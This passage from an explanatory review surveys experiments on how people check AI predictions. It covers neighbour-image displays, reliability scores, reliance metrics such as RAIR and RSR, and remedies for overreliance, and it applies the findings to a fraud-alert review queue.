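Neighbours can be especially misleading if they all come from the predicted class. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested this with 709 non-expert online participants. Some judged labels for everyday objects and others for 200 bird species. Each participant saw 30 images with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The researchers drew equal numbers of right and wrong labels for each display.

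One group had no explanation. Another saw up to five of the most similar training images that belonged to the predicted class. For a third, the classifier first ranked similar images again by how well small patches of them matched the new image, and the display drew boxes around the five best-matching patches, such as the two birds' heads. A fourth group saw this third display without the boxes. The results for birds were:

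| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 41% |
| Similar images | 96% | 33% |
| Images ranked by matching patches, no boxes | 93% | 39% |
| Images ranked by matching patches, with boxes | 86% | 53% |

(The 96%, 93% and 39% follow from the overall accuracy and rejection rates, given that half the labels were wrong.)

People who saw similar images accepted two thirds of the wrong labels. The images resembled the bird whether or not the label was right, and the display left out similar birds of other species. In one case, the model labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four participants who saw similar images without boxes accepted the label, while all three who saw boxes marking the matched parts rejected it. The boxes may have helped people notice parts that matched poorly, or see that the model had matched patches of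 background.

The classifiers made mistakes on different images, so the group without explanations may have had errors that were easier to spot. The comparison between the displays with and without boxes is more reliable because both used the same classifier. The boxes improved overall accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7%, but people rejected more of the correct labels when they saw them.

For everyday objects, participants did best without any explanation, scoring 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw similar images. Most people can recognise common objects without seeing other examples. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found that similar images helped people with everyday objects. The earlier experiment used one classifier for all participants and the later one used several, so differences between classifiers may explain some of the later result.

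### Catching errors or rejecting more of everything

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tried to make the similar bird images shown to people less one-sided. Instead of five images of the predicted species, the new display showed one image from each of the five species the model ranked most likely. Of 60 participants without special knowledge of birds, 33 used the old display and 27 used the new one. Again, half of the images in the pool had wrong labels.

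With the new display, participants rejected 49% of the wrong labels, up from 22%, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones, 80% instead of 91%. Greater suspicion of all labels could produce the same pattern, so the improvement on wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that participants got better at recognising errors.

The two rates together suggest that people could tell wrong labels from right ones, at least a little. In a sample where half the labels were wrong, people rejected more than twice as often with the new display, but about 71% of rejections were justified with either display. This share would normally have fallen if people had only become more willing to reject. The labels they accepted were also right more often with the new display, 61% of the time instead of 54%.

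Whether that is worth the extra suspicion depends on how many predictions are wrong. The bird classifier was right 88.6% of the time on its full test set. If people kept the same habits on an ordinary sample of its labels, they would be right 83% of the time with the old display and 76% with the new one, both worse than accepting every label. In a queue where 60% of predictions are wrong, like the example fraud queue, the new display would instead raise their accuracy from 50% to 62%.

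In the example queue of 80 frauds and 120 false alarms, reviewers with these acceptance rates would block about 32 fewer honest payments with the new display but miss nine more frauds. The new display would be worthwhile only if a missed fraud cost less than about 3.6 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. Fraud analysts would not behave exactly like people judging birds, but a fraud team could repeat this calculation with its own results.

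The heartbeat neighbours did not have this drawback, because participants agreed with more right predictions and fewer wrong ones. The physicians could see neighbours from every class, in the proportions in which they occurred. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people could see whether the model had been wrong about the neighbours. Both displays could therefore provide evidence for or against a prediction. Apart from its confidence figure, the old bird display could only provide evidence for a prediction, and people who used it accepted nearly every prediction.

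### A reliability score for skin lesions

There is less evidence on reliability scores than on neighbours. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment with a reliability score. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected data, and recruited 418 people in the UK to assess an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions.

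Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a picture, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score from 0 to 100 and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. The reliability score was calculated using a version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best received a bonus.

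The researchers used five versions of the introduction and five sets of cases. The shortest introduction gave no example predictions, and the fullest gave a reliable and an unreliable example and showed that rotating or blurring a picture could change the result. Each set of cases had a different mixture of right and wrong predictions.

Participants' ratings did not get closer to the system's real performance over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses, so participants who trusted a wrong prediction had no direct way to find out.

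On average, the set of cases people saw explained 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the system's measured performance, and the introduction they read explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But much of that 31% could arise even if people noticed no differences. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, and the system is right about 60% of one set and 90% of another. The gap between trust and accuracy is then 10 points for the first set and 20 for the second. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained another 5.4%.

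People who read about the system's weaknesses trusted its predictions slightly more than those who read the shortest introduction, about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. Participants also hardly distinguished between the three ratings, and their trust correlated with their estimates of accuracy at 0.87.

The reliability score was on screen in every case, so the experiment did not measure its effect. The existing data could still show whether people paid attention to the score. Every set included cases where the signals disagreed, such as one with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11, and researchers could check whether people trusted those predictions less than similar ones with high reliability scores. Ventura and colleagues leave that analysis to later work.

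### Radiologists searching for similar scans

Physicians can also use similar cases without a prediction from a model. A radiologist selects part of a scan, and software searches an archive for similar-looking scans with known diagnoses. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* tested such a tool on MRI scans. Radiologists made the right diagnosis in 57 of 102 attempts (56%) with their usual reference sources and in 72 of 102 (71%) with the search tool alone. With both, they were right in 25 of 30 attempts (83%).

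The tool helped most with easy cases, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. On cases classed as really hard, accuracy rose only from 40% to 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for lung scans is weaker. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, accuracy among radiologists in training was 36% without the tool and 54% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper cites a study by Haubold and colleagues in which the same tool raised residents' accuracy from 18% to 34%. Those residents could not consult any reference source in the session without the tool, so part of their gain may come from having a reference at all.

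These radiologists were making a diagnosis rather than checking one, so they had no wrong prediction to persuade themselves to accept. Their results still suggest that similar cases contain information experts can use. *Mind the gap*, a review of such tools, warns that this depends on the retrieved cases having reliable diagnoses, since a similar-looking scan with the wrong diagnosis can mislead.

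### Who can use neighbours

The physicians in the heartbeat study used medical knowledge to tell which differences between traces mattered, which variation was normal, and when a minority of the neighbours was more relevant than the majority. The people judging baseball photographs mostly seem to have followed the majority, and those judging birds often accepted a general resemblance. This suggests that reviewers need to know the subject to get the most from neighbours.

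But the studies differ in much more than their participants' expertise, and no experiment on checking predictions gave experts and novices the same display. Chen and colleagues' participants did well with neighbours on everyday topics like income, which they could reason about without special training. The MRI study compared radiologists at different career stages and found no clear pattern. Accuracy rose from 62% to 79% for residents and from 41% to 77% for senior physicians, but fell from 59% to 53% for board-certified radiologists, who ranked between the two. The groups were small, and only the senior physicians' change was statistically significant.

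Experience also doesn't guarantee that people will interpret poor neighbours correctly. Heartbeats that looked the same but had different labels puzzled some physicians. The specialists who labelled them had seen the beats before and after each one, which neither the model nor the participants were given. Fraud analysts could face a similar puzzle if an investigator settled an earlier case with a phone call that isn't in the record.

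None of these experiments used payments. A physician can overlay several heartbeats and see at once where they differ, but an analyst has to compare payments field by field. The income task is the most similar to reviewing payments, but its profiles contained only nine facts, while the merchant's fraud model uses 111 features.

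## Why reviewers accept wrong predictions and what reduces it

In the heartbeat and bird experiments, people accepted roughly half to three quarters of the wrong predictions they saw. Some people may have given up a correct judgement because the model disagreed, while others would have made the same mistake without a model. A change that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the other, so it helps to measure them separately.

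### Measures of reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. Accepting a wrong prediction counts as overreliance, and rejecting a right one as underreliance. In 20 of the experiments, people judged each case before they saw the prediction, so the researchers could tell when the prediction had changed someone's mind.

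Suppose an analyst decides whether each of 100 payments is fraudulent, then sees the model's prediction for each and decides again. The model is right on 70 of them.

| Analyst's first judgement | Model's prediction | Payments | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |

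Researchers calculate several measures from such a table:

- Agreement with right predictions is 60 out of 70, or 86%, so underreliance is 14%.
- Recovery is the share of wrong predictions for which the person still reaches the right answer. Here it is 9 out of 30, or 30%, so overreliance is 70%.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the analyst's own mistakes that they corrected when the model was right, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%.
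- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the analyst's right judgements that they kept when the model was wrong, which is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

The model turned a right answer into a wrong one in only six of the 21 cases where the analyst accepted a wrong prediction. In the other 15, the analyst had already made the same mistake. The overreliance figure of 70% counts both kinds of case. RAIR and RSR, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues (2023), leave out cases where the analyst and the model agreed from the start.

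RAIR and RSR are best read together. An analyst who always followed the model would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both. Neither method distinguishes good advice from bad, and in both cases the scores add up to about 100%. The analyst in the table has a total of 120%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

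### Accuracy gained by copying

The analyst's accuracy rose from 60% to 69% with the model's help. Copying every prediction would have raised it to 70% without catching any of the model's errors. When a model is more accurate than its reviewers, a rise in their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they are checking it well.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to show the value of explanations. The table gives four of its examples. The figures are accuracy, except for hypoxaemia, where they are AUROC.

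| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an AI that gives explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting hypoxaemia | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People did better with the AI in every case, but the AI would have done better still without them.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people working with an AI do better than either people or the AI alone. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and ran studies with 1,626 users in total. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence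 did better than both, at 89%. When the words behind the prediction were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the prediction and confidence on any of the three tasks.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, but notes that researchers still largely don't know when a person and an AI together will outperform either alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often helped people no more than the prediction alone.

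### The pull of a prediction

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effect of a prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. In their first study, 27 people worked out which panels were missing from visual patterns. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation.

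| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. They could have gained much more from the AI, which the screen described as right about 76% of the time. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's.

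Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance when they reanalysed data from ten earlier experiments. When the AI was right and disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time (RAIR). When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time (RSR). People who have already made up their minds seem to rely on the AI too little, so overreliance is more of a danger for reviewers without a firm opinion of their own.

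The effort of checking a prediction also affects whether reviewers accept a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weighed the work of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They were less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. People who lack expertise also tend to rely on AI more as a task gets harder. A fraud analyst with a long queue has a reason to save effort on each alert, even if the bank would lose a lot from a mistake.

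### Explanations as arguments

An explanation for a wrong prediction usually presents the evidence for that prediction. A reader may take it as an argument that the prediction is right, as the physicians did when they convinced themselves that wrong readings of highlighted heartbeats were correct.

Bansal and colleagues saw this effect when they separated the cases by whether the AI was right. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, and any gains when it was right were too small to improve accuracy overall. For book reviews, people were about 5% more accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes made them wary.

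They also tried to make the explanations less one-sided by also highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions. This is only useful if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Language models can write fluent explanations, which might make wrong predictions even more convincing. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 online participants, who predicted whether pupils would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older language model, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

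The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy was about the same in every group. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance. People followed both right and wrong predictions more often with explanations, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations made people much slower to respond. A plain explanation may therefore be more likely to cause overreliance than one that sounds like an advertisement.

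Cohen and colleagues got opposite results on two kinds of reasoning task. They tested 100 people on visual puzzles and 80 on LSAT questions, in groups of 20. The AI was right in about 60% of cases. One group saw an explanation written by a language model, and another saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer.

| Task | Information shown with the prediction | Agreement with right predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions |
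|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The puzzle results do not clearly show that explanations caused overreliance. Agreement was high and recovery very low among people who saw explanations, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The explanations and probabilities also came with predictions from different AI systems, which may have made different kinds of mistakes. In addition, recovery required people to find the right answer themselves, and people without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Many of those who failed to recover may therefore have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong one.

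On the LSAT questions, people who saw language-model explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by experts. The language-model group was the only one to do better than the AI alone. The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line and notice where it goes wrong, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check.

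### Nothing to check the prediction against

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong prediction because they don't know the fact that would expose it. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) studied this with an AI that answers questions from short passages. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in a film, and the AI answered "Alicia Vikander". Readers can learn from the passage that Vikander was in the film but not that she is Swedish, so those who don't already know her nationality can't tell that the answer is wrong.

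About 95 online participants each judged ten AI answers, seven of which were right. Those who saw only an incomplete passage agreed with 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, and were fairly confident. One participant noticed that information was missing but accepted the answers anyway, because "most of the time, AI made the right prediction".

That reasoning can be sensible. If an AI is right 70% of the time and someone has no way to check its answers, accepting all of them gives that person the best chance of being right. But accepting every alert would work badly in the example fraud queue, where only 40% are right.

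### Deciding before seeing the prediction

One way to reduce a prediction's influence on reviewers is to have them commit to an answer before they see it. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. They list explanations based on features or examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect.

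Answering before seeing the AI's answer has a drawback, because people hold on to their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Berger and colleagues found that people who had already answered rejected about two thirds of the AI's corrections. It is unclear how many of these rejections came from answering first, because the comparison did not include people who saw the AI's answer immediately.

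Deciding twice also takes longer, and it is hard to do with fraud alerts, because an analyst whose queue contains only alerts already knows what the model predicted. The bank would have to mix in payments that the model did not flag, and analysts would spend time on those too. Some of those payments could come from the random audits that Deng's method requires.

Little of this evidence comes from professionals. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices.

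### Learning where the model fails

Reviewers who know which cases a model gets wrong could save their effort for those. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a short course to teach this. An algorithm chooses the examples one at a time, assuming that a person will apply what they learn from each example to all sufficiently similar cases. At each step, it picks the example and the surrounding region that would most reduce the person's remaining errors. For each example, the trainee goes through four steps:

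1. They answer a question, or leave it to the AI.
2. They find out the right answer and what the AI answered.
3. They compare two contrasting cases from the edge of the region and see the words that are typical of it.
4. They write down a rule, such as that the AI is good at questions about music.

The researchers tested the course on 150 online workers in three groups. One group took the course with nine examples, another took a simpler course with examples chosen using LIME, and the third had no training. In the test, the trained groups decided whether to leave a question to the AI without seeing its answer, while the untrained group could see it. Scores measure how closely the final answers matched the right ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

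| Questions | With the course | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Answered by the participant | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The course helped people recognise which questions to answer themselves, but they also left the AI more questions that it got wrong. The two effects cancelled out. The course took about ten extra minutes.

Half the people who took the course wrote accurate rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that teaching works when people draw the right lessons. It may also mean that careful participants did better at both the rules and the questions. With the LIME examples, only 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

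The task was easier to teach than a real one would be. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, because the errors of a real model they examined formed only a few small regions. A bank could teach its analysts about a group of false alarms like the hotel chain's late charges, but many of its fraud model's errors probably don't follow such a simple rule.

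### Learning how sure to be

Reviewers also need to judge how far to trust their own opinion. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn this by watching a model express uncertainty. 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback, then practised with a model that was 94% accurate and gave its prediction after each of their estimates. In the final test, they judged images without the model or feedback.

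All participants practised with the same model. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its high accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. On the researchers' fitted curve, when people in this group said 95%, the true figure was about 70% at the start and about 83% by the end. Accuracy rose by three to four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display therefore seems mainly to have taught people to be less certain, rather than to recognise the cells better.

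The final test did not include the model, so the experiment does not show whether better-calibrated people accept fewer wrong predictions. Showing cautious probabilities in daily work could also do harm, because reviewers who took them at face value would underrate the model and might reject correct predictions. A team could avoid this by using the cautious probabilities only for training.

### Showing confidence only when it is likely to help

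A model's confidence can warn people about an unreliable prediction, but they may stop paying attention if it is always on the screen. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system that decides when to show it. For each task, the system estimates the AI's chance of success, p. It also predicts how likely the person is to give the task to the AI if they see its confidence (r₁) and if they don't (r₀). It shows the confidence if doing so would bring the person's behaviour sufficiently closer to the AI's real reliability:

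|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p| > threshold

Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of success, and the cue would lower the person's chance of relying on it from 70% to 30%. The gap between reliance and success would shrink from 50 to 10 percentage points, so the cue is worth showing. If the AI has a 90% chance of success and the person would almost certainly rely on it without the cue, the system can leave it out.

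Fukuchi and Yamada tested the system on 52 online workers, who read distorted characters in images and could give any image to an AI. Their choices about which images to give the AI got worse when the system left out cues at random, but stayed about as good when it selected which cues to leave out. The selective system requires less attention, but the test did not show that it leads to better decisions than showing the confidence cue every time.

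The main drawback is the amount of data needed before anyone can use the system. It learned how people respond to cues from records of 151 other people, who each did 60 images, and it still predicted their choices correctly only about 82% of the time. The researchers also used those earlier records as the comparison group, so they did not assign people at random to the two ways of choosing cues. None of the participants were professionals doing their usual work.

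### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the prediction from reviewers. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge the case separately. Their judgment stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person judges the case without advice and settles it. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

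If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

If h and a are both 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or about 90%. The improvement is smaller if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues estimated how the procedure would perform using data from the ten experiments, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions. They calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided without advice. On all ten data sets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Some of the data came from dermatologists judging skin lesions and experienced doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, so this is the only remedy here with substantial evidence from professionals.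 However, nobody in these experiments actually worked under the procedure.

The gain comes from the way it settles disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Right answer if the AI is right | Right answer if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| Second person decides without advice | 71% | 47% |

The second person is only slightly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since the two figures add up to 118% instead of 114%. The main difference is that the second person sides with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of all cases. On these averages, the second person settles about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, the same number as if they always sided with the AI. Much of the improvement over advice therefore comes from relying more on an accurate AI.

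This is a serious problem for fraud alerts. Compared with advice, the procedure raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. If the same effects held in a queue where only 40% of alerts were right, the procedure would lower accuracy by about three points. It would do better than advice only if more than about 53% of alerts were right. Like deciding first, it would also need a mixed queue, so that analysts could not guess the prediction.

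The procedure also takes up the second person's time. Disagreements ranged from 22% of cases for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews. A hospital or bank could reserve its most experienced staff for these cases. Berger and colleagues found that people of every skill level gained more from the procedure than from advice if the second person was average or better, but did worse if the second person was weak.

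Cohen and colleagues used answers they had already collected on the visual puzzles to calculate the effect of combining the AI with only one person. Software accepts the AI's answer if its probability is well above the next highest, and otherwise uses the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but lowered recovery from 37.5% to 31.2%. The method still needs a test on new cases.

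### Giving reviewers the source documents

Goyal and colleagues tested whether supplying missing background information makes people less likely to accept wrong answers. A second group of participants saw the same questions and answers along with that information, such as a passage about Vikander's nationality. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%, while agreement with right answers stayed at about 88%. This result is unusually good because people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

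Even so, people with all the necessary facts accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Highlighting the important sentences did not reduce that share further. People with the background reported more confidence in their judgements, including the wrong ones, though these increases did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. They also had more to read, and all were online workers.

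Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use such documents when they check facts. They showed each of 208 online workers eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents the AI had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

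Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the types of explanation. All the groups had the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how much the documents helped. Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources. This is probably because Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict.

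Participants partly relied on explanations instead of reading the documents. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the documents more. The reduced reading did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and participants could see when a quotation did not support the verdict.

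The drawbacks are that people spend time reading and don't use some of the correct verdicts. Participants took about half an hour to complete the eight claims and the questionnaires, and they sent 27% of the correct verdicts for more research. In a fraud team, each of those verdicts would mean another phone call or a referral to a senior colleague.

Documents can mislead people too. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names from documents, some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. A fraud analyst should therefore be able to see where a piece of evidence came from, such as whether a delivery confirmation is from the courier or from the customer whose payment is under review.
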